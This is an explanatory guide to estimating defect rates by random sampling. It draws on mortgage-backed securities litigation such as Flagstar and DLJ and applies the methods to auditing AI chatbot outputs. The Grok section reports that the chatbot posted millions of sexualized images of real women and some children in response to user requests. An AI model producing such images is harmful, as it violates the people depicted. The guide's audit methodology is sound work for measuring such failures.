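# How to Establish Defect Rates in AI Outputs by Sampling

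## What a sample of loans or AI outputs can show

A defect rate is the share of items in a collection that fail a written standard. If the collection is small, an inspector can check every item. If it has thousands or millions of items, the inspector checks a sample and uses its defect rate as an estimate for the rest. Factories have accepted and rejected batches of goods this way since the 1920s, and American courts have debated the practice since 2010 in lawsuits over bad mortgage loans. People who audit AI systems now need to sample too, because a popular chatbot can write millions of responses in a day, too many for people to read.

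The loan suits are useful for learning the method because both sides had a great deal of money at stake and paid experts to look for flaws in each other's samples in open court. The running example is a 2013 judgment against Flagstar, a Michigan bank.

### Loan pools and the promises behind them

A bank can pool thousands of home loans and sell them to a trust instead of waiting decades for borrowers to repay. The trust pays for the loans by selling bonds, then passes the borrowers' monthly payments on to the bondholders. These bonds are called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS).

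The bondholders never meet the borrowers and mostly never see the loan files. Instead, the seller gives them a set of promises, which lawyers call representations and warranties. In *Assured Guaranty Municipal Corp. v. Flagstar Bank, FSB*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2013) described a typical set. Flagstar had created two pools of home equity lines of credit, which let owners borrow against the value of their homes. The 2005 pool held approximately 10,000 loans worth about $600 million, and the 2006 pool held just over 5,000 worth about $300 million. Flagstar's contracts contained around 75 promises about the loans, and two of them mattered most at trial. One was that Flagstar had made each loan in good faith and according to its own lending rules. The other was that nobody involved, including the borrower and the appraiser, had committed fraud, negligence or error. If a promise was untrue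 of a loan in a way that materially harmed the other side, Flagstar had 90 days to fix the problem. Otherwise, it had to take the loan back or replace it with a sound one.

Assured Guaranty, a bond insurer, agreed to pay the bondholders if the borrowers' money ran short. Its backing raised the bonds' credit rating to AAA from BBB, a rating at which they had effectively no market. Before signing, Assured reviewed 125 loan files from one pool and 250 from the other, but not for fraud. One of its executives testified that the company would not have insured the deals without Flagstar's promises. When borrowers defaulted, Assured paid about $90 million in claims and demanded that Flagstar buy back the bad loans, but Flagstar had bought back only seven.

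To prove its case one loan at a time, Assured would have had to re-underwrite some 15,000 files, with an experienced lender reviewing each one again to decide whether Flagstar should have made the loan under its own rules. Assured's lending expert, Rebecca Walzak, had a team of eight underwriters and a supervisor, who took four weeks to review 800 files. At that pace, 15,000 files would take about 75 weeks, not counting the time Flagstar's experts would need for their own review.

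Lawrence, Rome and Teymoorian (2018), in *The Rise And Fall Of Statistical Sampling In RMBS Cases*, describe the usual way around this. The plaintiff hires a statistician to draw a sample, a second expert to re-underwrite the loans in it, and a third to extrapolate, which means applying the rate found in the sample to the whole pool. In 2010 a New York judge, Eileen Bransten, approved samples of 400 loans per population in a suit by the insurer MBIA against the lender Countrywide. Rakoff accepted the same approach three years later and awarded Assured $89.2 million plus interest. The "fall" in the article's title refers to later judges who refused samples where the contract spoke of loans one by one. (Its authors had represented lenders in such a case.)

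### The same job with AI outputs

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and the chatbot wrote ten million responses last month. A reviewer who reads one response a minute can read 480 in an eight-hour day, so reading all ten million would take more than 80 years of working days. Another AI model could label them much faster, but people would still have to check a sample of its labels to find out how often it is wrong.

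So the auditor is roughly where Assured was, and needs the same few terms.

The *population*, or pool, is everything the conclusion is about. Assured's population was every loan in a trust. The auditor's might be every response in October, or only the responses to medical questions that month, which are different populations with different defect rates.

A *unit* is the single thing that the reviewer counts as defective or sound. In the loan cases, the obvious unit was a loan. With AI outputs, the unit could be a response or a whole conversation, and the choice can change the defect rate a great deal. Suppose a sample has 1,000 conversations of 20 responses each, and 50 of the conversations contain one harmful response. Then 0.25% of responses are harmful, but 5% of conversations contain a harmful response. Both figures are correct, so a company that wants to look good can publish the lower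 one.

A *defect* is a unit that fails the written standard, and the *defect rate* is the share of units in the population that are defective. In the loan cases, a defect was a loan with a material breach of the seller's promises, and Rakoff had held that a breach was material if it raised Assured's risk of loss. Flagstar objected that materiality comes in degrees, whereas Assured's statistician had designed his sample for yes-or-no answers. Rakoff replied that even if the judgment involved matters of degree, Flagstar either had to repurchase a given loan or did not. Harm from an AI response also comes in degrees. An auditor can set a threshold in advance, or set several and report a defect rate for each, but each rate still counts every unit as either defective or not.

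The *sampling frame* is the list someone draws the sample from. It should match the population but often doesn't. A trust can use its schedule of loans as the frame, and an AI company can use its logs, though these may leave out customers who pay for their data not to be stored, or a product that another team runs.

In a simple *random sample*, every unit on the list has the same chance of selection, and so does every possible combination of units. This prevents anyone's hunch about which items look bad from biasing the result. Assured's statistician, Nelson Lipshutz, drew 400 loans at random from each pool. He compared each sample with its pool on seven traits, including the property's state, the borrower's credit score and the debt-to-income ratio, and found no statistically significant differences. Flagstar objected that he had not checked two other traits, the original loan size and whether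 the borrower was up to date on payments. Lipshutz answered that a random sample of sufficient size can estimate the share of loans with any trait, tested or not. Rakoff agreed, and noted that Flagstar had offered no evidence of a mismatch on the two untested traits.

Lipshutz was right about that, and it is the main reason to insist on random selection. Matching on seven traits is reassuring, but the seven could not include the lending errors Assured cared about, because nobody knew which loans had them. A random draw balances even the traits nobody has measured, apart from chance differences whose likely size can be calculated.

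### Why 400 loans were enough

The result of that calculation is a *confidence interval*, a range around the sample's rate. If Lipshutz had drawn a thousand separate samples of 400 from the same pool, their defect rates would have varied slightly. About 950 of the 95% confidence intervals around those rates would have contained the pool's true rate. The 95% describes how often the method works over many uses. Lipshutz had only one sample per pool, so he could not tell whether its interval contained the true rate.

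Lipshutz wanted an estimate with a 95% chance of being within five percentage points of the truth, and he calculated that he needed at least 371 loans from the larger pool and 358 from the smaller. Rakoff's opinion does not give the formula, but the textbook formula produces both numbers.

Start with a population so large that taking out a few units changes nothing. Let p be the true defect rate and n the number of units in the sample. The rate found in the sample will vary from draw to draw with a standard deviation of

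√( p(1 − p) / n )

and for samples of this size about 95% of draws fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth. Set 1.96 standard deviations equal to the margin of error you want, call it E, and solve for n:

n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

There is an obvious snag, which is that p is the very thing nobody knows yet. The way out is to assume the worst. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25, so a sample big enough for that case is big enough for any other. With E at five points, or 0.05:

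n₀ = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.16

So about 384 loans would do for an enormous pool. Flagstar's pools were not enormous, and that helps a little. A statistician who draws without putting loans back learns about a noticeable slice of the pool directly, and only the remainder is in doubt. The finite-population correction accounts for this. With N as the number of units in the population:

n = n₀ / ( 1 + (n₀ − 1) / N )

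For exactly 10,000 loans, the sample size is 384.16 / 1.0383, or 370. Lipshutz's 371 corresponds to a slightly larger pool, which fits Rakoff's "approximately 10,000". His 358 for the smaller pool corresponds to a little over 5,000 loans, which also fits. He then rounded both up to 400.

The same formula can be run for pools of any size, always for plus or minus five points at 95%:

| Units in the pool | Sample needed | Share of the pool |
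|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 278 | 28% |
| 5,000 | 357 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 370 | 3.7% |
| 100,000 | 383 | 0.38% |
| 10,000,000 | 384 | 0.004% |

(The last figure is 384.15 before rounding, so a stickler would draw 385.)

In the bottom row, a pool a thousand times the size of Flagstar's needs only 14 more items, which most people find hard to believe. If 10% of a pool is defective, a single random draw has a 10% chance of picking a defective item, whether the pool holds ten thousand items or ten million. How much we can learn from the sample depends on the number of draws. Pool size matters only through a small correction for items already taken out, which becomes negligible when the sample is a tiny fraction of the pool. "They only looked at 0.004% of the outputs" is therefore a poor objection to an AI audit, as long as the draw was random.

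The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin takes four times as many items. For a very large pool, a margin of 2.5 percentage points either way requires about 1,537 items, and a margin of one point requires 9,604.

Walzak judged 340 of the 400 loans from the larger pool to be defective, a rate of 85%. Because 85% is well away from one half, the margin is smaller than the planned five points. It is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400), or about 3.5 points, which gives an interval from 81.5% to 88.5%. In the smaller pool she found 266 defective, or 66.5%, with a margin of about 4.6 points. Both intervals are well above 50%, so a margin of five points was enough to show that Flagstar had not mostly kept its promises.

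An estimated defect rate of 0% to 5% would be useless for many AI audits, where even one dangerous response in a thousand can matter. Measuring such rare defects requires bigger samples and different methods.

Extrapolation puts the number of defective loans in the larger pool at about 8,500, but it cannot show which of the 9,600 unread files they are in, and a larger sample would not change this for the files still unread.

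### What the margin of error leaves out

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which items were drawn, and in real disputes that is often the smallest worry.

An incomplete list is the easiest problem to overlook. Suppose the auditor's list omits one million of the ten million responses because they came from a voice product whose logs are stored on another server. The nine million listed responses have a defect rate of 1% and the missing million have a rate of 10%, so the true rate is 1.9%. A random sample from the list will give an estimate near 1%, and a larger sample will only narrow the margin of error around that figure.

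Reviewers also reach wrong verdicts on individual items. If 1% of responses are truly defective, and a reviewer catches 90% of those but mistakenly flags 2% of the sound ones, the reported rate will be about 2.9%. That is nearly three times the true rate, because sound responses far outnumber defective ones. In *Flagstar*, the main dispute was over verdicts on individual loans. Walzak called 606 of the 800 loans defective, while Flagstar's own expert, who examined 126 of those, agreed with her on three. Sampling did not cause that disagreement, and it could have remained even if both of them had reviewed every loan in the pool.

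The party under audit can also distort the result. If it removes half the defective responses from a log before handing it over, a 2% defect rate becomes about 1%, and even a perfectly random sample of the remaining responses will give an estimate near 1%. A company could also tighten its safety filters for the month it knows the auditor will examine. Flagstar could not go back and remake its loans from 2005, but an AI developer runs the system and keeps the logs, and it can change either overnight.

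A larger sample does not reduce any of these errors. An auditor with money for 10,000 reviews will often do better to read 2,000 responses and spend the rest checking the list, the reviewers and the logs.

### Who now requires outside audits

Until recently, AI companies could decide whether to let outsiders check their systems. Illinois began to change that with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law requires annual independent audits, unlike the comparable laws in California and New York. Cooley (2026), another law firm, likens the change to the third-party audits in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

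The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits, from 1 January 2028, of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train the largest models. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not tie the payment to the results. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and insist that the auditor work on its premises, which matters to anyone worried about interference with the audit.

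The Act's audit provisions do not set a sample size, margin of error or any other rule for sampling, including how to select the sample, and they do not require a defect rate. They call for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and a report that states its methodology. An auditor could probably comply by examining policies, records and internal controls without estimating how often the model's outputs are harmful. If the auditor does sample, the report should at least explain how, although the developer may redact some of the explanation.

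The federal arrangement is looser. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's internal controls are working, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord set no dates, but some were added in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. Neither the reported terms of the accord nor the December commitments specify how many outputs an auditor must examine or who picks them.

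## Deciding whether to prove a rate or a fault in each item

The new audit rules mostly leave the method to the auditor. Before drawing a sample, the auditor has to decide what the result is supposed to prove. It could be a claim about a population, such as "Two percent of this chatbot's medical answers are dangerous", or about one item, such as "This chatbot gave a diabetic man in Ohio a dangerous answer on 4 October". A random sample can support the first claim, but it can't prove anything about the man in Ohio unless it happens to include his conversation.

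Judges in the mortgage cases disagreed for years about whether a plaintiff demanding that a seller buy back bad loans was making a claim about the pool or about each loan. A sample of a few hundred files could settle a claim about the pool, but a claim about each loan might require the plaintiff to prove defects in thousands of loans one by one.

### The case for letting a sample decide

In its 2010 dispute with Countrywide, MBIA asked to review only about 6,000 of some 368,000 loans. New York judges admit an expert's method if specialists in the field generally accept it. Lawrence and colleagues recount that the judge, Bransten, found that sampling met that test because it is a common way to present evidence about large populations.

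She was right about the statistics, since a sample of 400 loans was enough even for the largest pool, which held around 48,000. But the general acceptance of sampling only shows that it measures rates well. Whether a plaintiff has to prove a rate depends on the contract, and statisticians have no special authority on what a contract requires.

In 2013, Flagstar argued that under the contract Assured had to identify each loan to start the 90-day period. Rakoff disagreed. He held that Assured's complaint of "pervasive breaches" in the trusts obliged Flagstar to buy back every materially defective loan in them. He added that Flagstar's right to repair individual loans no longer mattered because the 90 days had passed. This last point looks circular, because for any loan Assured had not named, the 90 days had passed only if a general complaint could start the period.

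A better argument for sampling is that these suits have one payer and one payee. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 loans of equal value and a sample shows that 30% are defective. The seller owes the price of about 3,000 loans, and the trust receives the same sum whichever 3,000 they are. Identifying the defective loans would cost a great deal and barely change who gets the money, because each bondholder owns a share of the whole pool's income.

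New York's First Department, the appeals court that covers Manhattan, sided with sampling in 2019 and again in 2020. The 2019 decision, *Home Equity Mortgage Trust Series 2006-1 v. DLJ Mortgage Capital, Inc.* (FindLaw), let four trusts use a sample to prove both liability and damages against DLJ, a Credit Suisse company. A trial judge had approved sampling in 2013, and DLJ had filed notice of an appeal that it never pursued. The two sides then spent four years agreeing on the files and lending rules for the sampled loans. The appeals judges saw no reason "in this case" to undo that work. The decision is therefore weaker support for sampling than it sounds, because it is closer to a ruling on DLJ's delay than on sampling.

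The 2020 decision went further. Ambac, another bond insurer, was suing Countrywide over 17 deals backed by more than 375,000 loans. Bransten (2018) gave those figures in *Ambac Assur. Corp. v Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.*, when she refused to bar sampling, and the First Department upheld her. *First Department Endorses Sampling in RMBS Put-Back Litigation* (Schlam Stone & Dolan, 2020) quotes the court's ruling that plaintiffs like Ambac could introduce sampling evidence "despite the language of the repurchase protocol", which is the contract's procedure for fixing or buying back a loan. (The firm represents investors, who gain from such rulings.) So the judges had considered the contract's wording and decided that it did not rule out a sample, but the quoted passage doesn't include their reason. The ruling also only lets Ambac introduce the evidence, which a judge or jury could still find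 too weak.

### The case for going loan by loan

Federal judges in New York were meanwhile becoming less receptive to sampling. In *Retirement Board v. Bank of New York Mellon* (2014), investors sued over hundreds of trusts at once. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, acknowledged that trial judges had sometimes allowed sampling within a trust, but noted that the investors could cite no case in which a single sample drawn across hundreds of trusts had proved liability for each one.

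This objection is sound statistically as well as legally. A sample of 400 loans spread over 300 trusts would include only one or two loans per trust. If 20% of the sampled loans were defective, we could not tell from the sample whether every trust had a 20% defect rate, or whether 60 trusts had only defective loans and the other 240 had none.

Judge Kevin Castel then rejected sampling even within a trust. In *MARM v. UBS* (2015), he pointed out that the contracts required the seller to cure or repurchase "such Mortgage Loan", in the singular, at a price calculated for that loan. Two years later, the court in *BlackRock v. Wells Fargo* reasoned that repurchase was the only remedy the contracts allowed and required a finding of material breach in a particular loan, so sampling was inconsistent with what the parties had agreed. The court in *Royal Park v. Bank of New York Mellon* reached the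 same result in 2019.

In the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, trustees wanted to use a sample instead of producing 209,000 loan files. Judge Shelley Chapman had "serious concerns" about that. She left open whether they could offer a sample at trial, but ordered them to produce the files, identify every loan they wanted Lehman to buy back and explain why. Assured's team of nine had managed 200 files a week, a pace at which 209,000 files would take 20 years.

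The two lines of cases can be only partly reconciled. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that most of the early wins came from insurers with fraud claims, who only had to show an overall level of deception. A trust with a repurchase claim has to show a breach in a loan. This difference explains some of the results, but some of the judges disagreed with each other, since *Flagstar* was decided on breach of contract and the *Ambac* ruling expressly covered contract claims.

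Using a pool's defect rate to reach a verdict on each loan gives bad results, whatever the contract says. In an ordinary civil case, a plaintiff must show that its claim is more likely than not true. Suppose we know for certain that 80% of a pool of 5,000 loans is defective. Any unread loan is then 80% likely to be defective, so the seller would have to buy back all 5,000, including 1,000 sound ones. If the rate is 40%, no unread loan meets that standard, and the seller buys back nothing even though 2,000 loans are defective. A court can avoid both results by awarding a sum based on the rate or by having someone review the individual loan files.

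Reviewing the files one by one is slow. Castel held a three-week trial in *MARM* in 2016 and wrote a 239-page decision. According to Courthouse News, he held UBS responsible for 13 of the 20 "exemplar loans" he examined (65%), with thousands still to review. Loans chosen as examples are not a random sample, so nobody could extrapolate that rate to the rest. Castel appointed a special master, an outside lawyer who works through such details for a judge, to review the remaining loans. The suit had sought $2 billion. The parties settled for $850 million in July 2018, according to Orrick's *U.S. Bank and UBS Reach $850M Settlement in RMBS Put-Back Action*.

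### One trust and its 480 unlisted loans

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, considered the question of notice in a suit about a trust, HEAT 2007-1. DLJ had chosen the trust's 5,149 loans. In November 2011, a federal agency acting for Freddie Mac, the mortgage company, complained that 304 of them were not as DLJ had promised. The trustee, U.S. Bank, forwarded the complaint to DLJ in December and demanded that it buy back "all loans that breached", including the 304. In March 2012, U.S. Bank listed 900 more. DLJ agreed to buy back about 40.

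U.S. Bank sued in February 2013. Its expert later reviewed 1,059 of the loans and called 783 defective. Only 303 of the 783 were on the lists U.S. Bank sent before suing, so the parties disputed the other 480. The lower courts let those claims continue, reasoning that the December letter had given DLJ enough warning.

In March 2022, in *U.S. Bank National Association v. DLJ Mortgage Capital, Inc.*, Chief Judge DiFiore reversed the lower courts, with five colleagues joining her and one dissenting. She held that U.S. Bank had to give notice of each specific loan before suing over it. The contract described the remedy one loan at a time and based the price on that loan's unpaid balance. DLJ also had only 90 days to respond, and it needed to know which loan's file to inspect before it could decide whether the loan was defective. Naming the 480 loans in an expert's report years into the suit was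 too late.

In her dissent, Judge Jenny Rivera gave the example of a buyer of 100 cars whose dealer promises new tires on all of them and agrees to fix or take back any car with used ones. The buyer finds used tires on 20 cars and tells the dealer that he is still checking and wants every affected car put right. Surely the dealer then knows that the problem may go beyond those 20. Rivera also noted that the contract referred to the "Mortgage Loan or Mortgage Loans" that DLJ had to repurchase, and nowhere said that a notice must identify each one.

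The example is appealing, but a dealer can check the other 80 cars in an afternoon by looking at the wheels, while the loan files in this case ran to hundreds or thousands of pages. Still, both judges may have exaggerated how hard it was to review them. DiFiore thought it "hardly possible" to find unidentified bad loans within 90 days, and Rivera herself called it absurd to think DLJ could examine the whole pool in that time. At the pace of Assured's reviewers, a team of 18 would get through 5,149 files in about 90 days. That is a big job, but DLJ had received complaints about nearly a quarter of the pool. DiFiore's reading of the contract is more persuasive than her point about the deadline.

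Rivera's strongest objection was that the majority's rule gives sellers an incentive to ignore bad loans. A seller can ignore hundreds of them until someone else finds and lists them, and the work of listing grows with the number of bad loans. A seller with thousands of defects is therefore harder to hold to account than one with a few, because the other side may run out of time.

The decision settled what a notice must contain, but not whether a plaintiff may use a sample to prove a breach. SIFMA (2021), a securities industry trade group, had argued in a brief that sampling would undermine the loan-specific remedy, but the majority did not rule on the point. The decision rejected the First Department's view, in the 2019 case about the four trusts, that a general warning could cover loans named later. It left alone that court's separate approval of sampling as evidence.

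In principle, a trustee could give proper notice of 2,000 loans, wait 90 days and ask to prove by sample how many of them were defective. The seller would respond by quoting DiFiore's words about a "loan-by-loan approach", and many judges would probably agree with the seller, though they would be going further than DiFiore did.

She also left open another way to hold DLJ liable for the 480 loans. The contract required DLJ to act within 90 days of discovering a breach itself, even without notice. U.S. Bank therefore went to trial to show that DLJ had known about the breaches in those loans all along.

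### What DLJ knew, and about which loans

Justice Joel Cohen tried the case without a jury in early 2023. The First Department had already held in *Ambac* that a seller's duty also covers loans it "knew or should have known" were in breach (FindLaw reproduces the passage). Cohen applied that standard but required proof about individual loans or "identifiable groups of loans".

U.S. Bank had plenty of embarrassing evidence about DLJ's loan purchases. According to Cohen (2024) in *U.S. Bank N.A. v DLJ Mtge. Capital, Inc.*, DLJ's staff reviewed about 3% to 5% of newly acquired loans each month and kept a scorecard on each lender. Some scorecards showed critical defects in more than 20% of the loans checked. Employees called the company's checks a "joke" and referred to loans based on unverified incomes as "liar loans". DLJ also knowingly bought some ineligible loans to stay on good terms with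 the lenders.

At trial, Cohen asked U.S. Bank's lawyer whether critical defects in about 20% of the sampled loans could establish that DLJ had discovered breaches in the 480. The lawyer replied that the evidence was sufficient when viewed "holistically", but Cohen decided that it was not. The scorecards did not identify any loan in the trust, and a 20% defect rate means that four out of five loans from that lender had no critical defect. DLJ's own sampling showed that it knew it had a problem, but not that it knew which loans were affected.

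U.S. Bank did succeed with 34 of the 480, because it had records tied to those loans. Before DLJ bought one of them, its reviewers had noted that the lender "excluded debts", which made the borrower look better able to repay. For others, the company collecting the payments had warned DLJ that the particular loan carried a high risk of fraud.

The claim shrank like this:

| What happened to the loans | Number |
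|---|---|
| U.S. Bank challenged them at trial, out of 5,149 in the trust | 783 |
| No notice, and no proof that DLJ discovered a breach (includes 3 that U.S. Bank withdrew) | 446 |
| U.S. Bank had given notice but withdrew them after trial | 5 |
| U.S. Bank had given notice but did not prove a material breach | 122 |
| U.S. Bank proved a material breach | 210 |

Cohen rejected the claims on the 446 loans without deciding whether the loans were defective, though some surely were. U.S. Bank proved defects in 176, or 59%, of the 298 loans that had notice and that it did not withdraw. If the same share of the 446 was defective, DLJ escaped paying for about 260 bad loans. This is a rough guess, since the loans on U.S. Bank's early lists may have been worse than the others.

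The same numbers show the risk of careless extrapolation. U.S. Bank's expert had called all 783 loans defective, but Cohen upheld far fewer of those he judged on the merits. A payment based on the expert's verdicts would have charged DLJ for many loans that U.S. Bank could not prove were defective.

The process took a lot of work and time. U.S. Bank's proposed findings on individual loans filled 1,805 pages, and DLJ's filled 2,410. Cohen issued his decision on 31 December 2024, almost two years after the trial. According to Kasowitz, the trustee's law firm, the judgment was $66.6 million, or about $317,000 for each of the 210 loans. A settlement of $66.39 million became final in February 2026, 13 years after U.S. Bank sued.

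The parties could have avoided much of this by agreeing in 2007 that a neutral reviewer would judge a random sample of 400 loans and that the result would determine what DLJ owed. Instead, they agreed to a loan-by-loan procedure, which bound them. If a hospital buying a medical chatbot wants a refund whenever more than 1% of answers are wrong, the contract should provide for one, define a wrong answer, and specify who draws the sample. If the contract only promises to correct "any wrong answer", the vendor could argue, as DLJ did successfully, that faults must be handled one by one.

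### When a sample can support an individual claim

A rate estimated from a sample is sometimes close enough to the individual cases to support a conclusion about each one. The US Supreme Court considered such a situation in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). More than 3,000 workers at a pork plant in Iowa wanted overtime pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded how long each worker took.

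The workers' expert used 744 video observations to estimate the average time at 18 minutes a day in the cutting departments and just over 21 in the slaughtering department. A second expert added the relevant average to each worker's recorded hours to see who had worked more than 40 hours in a week. Tyson objected that the workers took different amounts of time, so an average could credit someone with minutes they never worked. A jury still awarded about $2.9 million, less than half of what the second expert had calculated.

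The Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to two. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that thousands of workers could rely on the same study together if one worker, suing alone, could have relied on it. He concluded that one worker could, because the workers did similar jobs in similar gear and Tyson had failed to keep records that the law required. A 1946 precedent already let workers use a reasonable estimate when such records were missing.

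Kennedy contrasted this with a 2011 case in which about 1.5 million women accused Walmart of discrimination. Their managers made separate decisions about pay and promotion, so one woman could not have used evidence about another woman's manager to prove her own claim.

Bad loans are more like the Walmart claims. If one borrower lied about her income, that reveals little about whether the next borrower did, and the lender usually has a file on each. So even without the contract's wording, the reasoning in *Tyson* would do little to help a trust prove that a particular loan was defective if no one had read its file.

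A defect rate may or may not be good evidence of a fault in a particular AI output. Suppose a parent says a chatbot told her to give her child a dangerous dose of a painkiller, but the operator has deleted the conversation. An auditor puts the same question to the same version of the chatbot 1,000 times, with the same settings, and gets the dangerous dose 990 times. If the parent can show that she asked the question, this result is good evidence that the chatbot gave her the dangerous answer. If the dangerous dose appears only 20 times, the test suggests that she probably received a safe answer.

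The test has to match her situation closely, since different wording or an earlier message in the conversation might change the answer. A court might also refuse to apply *Tyson* outside wage law. Her argument would be much stronger if the operator had breached a legal duty to keep the conversation, as Tyson did with its time records.

### Three claims about an AI system

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model if more than one in 1,000 of its answers to medical questions is dangerous. The promise concerns only a rate, so an auditor can check it with a random sample, provided the test questions represent the ones the promise covers. Engineers will want examples of dangerous answers to help them fix the model, but the release decision does not require a complete list.

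One confirmed failure is enough to disprove a promise that the model will *never* explain how to make a nerve agent. The auditor should therefore look for a failure using the prompts most likely to produce one, and does not need to estimate how common such failures are.

A regulator that wants to show that the operator has a systemic failure should first define the term, for instance as a defect rate above 1% for three months in a row. It also needs a separate sample for each product it wants to make a finding about, because a high average across ten products could come from two of them, which was the problem in *Retirement Board*. If the rule also requires fault by the company, the regulator needs evidence about how the company behaved. The kind of evidence that failed to prove DLJ's knowledge of particular loans would be very useful here. For example, if an operator's staff check 1% of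 conversations each month and find dangerous advice in 3% of those for six months while the company changes nothing, the regulator can show that the company knew about the rate and did not act.

That still would not show that the company knew about any particular conversation outside the 1%. But if an operator runs an automatic filter over *every* conversation, and the filter marks one as dangerous and stores the result, the operator has a record tied to that conversation, similar to the notes on the 34 loans. It is harder to say whether the operator "knew" about a warning that no employee read, though it could well count as knowing under a standard that includes what it should have known.

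One person's claim for compensation needs evidence about that person. The man in Ohio would have to show what the chatbot told him, that the answer was defective and that it caused him harm. A 2% defect rate would not be enough, because 98% of answers were fine. It might help him with a side issue, such as rebutting a claim by the company that nobody could have foreseen the error.

A regulator that wants to compensate everyone affected needs to know who they are as well as how many there are. Suppose a million people used the chatbot, and a random sample of 2,000 users includes 40 who received dangerous advice. The auditor can estimate that about 20,000 users received such advice, but can name only 40 of them. A mortgage trust could accept one payment for all its bad loans because the money went into a single fund. Here, an equal payment to all million users would send 98% of the money to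 people who never received dangerous advice. To pay the right people, the regulator has to search the full logs, or invite claims and check each person's conversation.

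## Listing the population and drawing the sample

To draw a sample, an auditor writes down the dates and the model version, chooses the unit, obtains a list of every unit, records the random seed, draws the units, keeps some reserves and logs every replacement. The order matters because nobody can list every conversation before deciding what counts as one. Recording the seed only after the draw also proves little, since someone could have tried fifty seeds and kept the one that gave the most flattering sample.

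### Three million images or 1.8 million

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on his social network, X. On 31 December 2025, Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

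The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a total of about 4.6 million. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000 were sexualized, or 65%, which the Center extrapolated to 3,002,712 of the total. The sample also included 101 sexualized images of children, which the Center extrapolated to more than 23,000, but this estimate is much less certain than the main one because it is based on only 101 images.

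The Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to classify each image as sexual or not. Its staff then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

The two totals differ by 1.2 million, and chance in the Center's draw can't explain that. With 20,000 random draws, the margin of error around 65% is about 0.7 points, or 31,000 images either way.

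Most of the gap comes from different definitions. The Center counted men, women and children, while the Times counted only women. The Independent reports that almost two million of the Center's images showed women, so leaving out everyone else removes about a million. The Center also counted anyone in revealing clothing, such as underwear or swimwear, as "sexualized", while the Times relied on its model's judgment and called its estimate conservative.

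The difference in period explains less of the gap. The Center started two days earlier, on 29 December, but its total was only about 200,000 images larger. Even if all of them were sexualized, they would account for a sixth of the gap. Sources also disagree on the Center's end date. The Times gives 8 January, while Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives 9 January. Grok was averaging nearly 490,000 images a day, so an auditor should record the hour and time zone as well as the date.

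Both groups' sampling frames included only images that Grok had posted publicly on X, so neither estimate covers images people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. The Times also applied the 41% to all nine days, although its 525,000 images came only from 1 to 7 January. Its article doesn't explain how the newspaper chose them, so the sample may not be random despite its size.

A third group's result makes the first two look more consistent, since all three roughly agree when they count roughly the same thing. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, which makes about 43% of all the images. The Center's count of women also comes to about 43%, and the Times had 41%. Some of this agreement is luck, because minimal attire is not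 quite the same as sexualized and AI Forensics used images from 25 December to 1 January.

On New Year's Day, about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), after X restricted what Grok's account would draw. The product's name had not changed, so an auditor has to define the "version" by its filters, standing instructions and app or website as well as its model.

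### Responses, conversations or users

With the dates and version fixed, the auditor chooses the unit. Suppose a chatbot had 10,000 users in October, who held 50,000 conversations and received 500,000 responses, of which 1,000 were dangerous. The logs could look like either of these:

| | Dangerous responses spread out | Dangerous responses concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous responses | 1,000 (0.2%) | 1,000 (0.2%) |
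| Conversations with at least one | 800 (1.6%) | 40 (0.08%) |
| Users with at least one | 700 (7%) | 10 (0.1%) |

The two chatbots have the same rate of unsafe responses, but the first chatbot's rate per user is 70 times the second's. Ten people may have spent the month trying to break the second chatbot, and nearly everyone else got no unsafe responses. A larger unit doesn't always give a higher rate. For example, the second chatbot's rate per conversation is less than half its rate per response.

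The best unit depends on how the harm happens. A single response can give away the recipe for a poison, so the response is a sensible unit for that harm. A chatbot that encourages someone's delusion over forty messages may never write one response that fails the standard by itself, so the reviewer has to judge the whole conversation. If the question is how many people were harmed, the unit is the user. A rate per user also needs a time period, because the longer people use a chatbot, the more of them will get at least one bad answer.

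The auditor should sample the same unit that the report will count. In a random sample of responses, each draw is 100 times as likely to pick a user who received 500 responses as one who received five, so the sample overrepresents heavy users. To estimate a rate per user, the auditor should sample users and then read the responses each one received.

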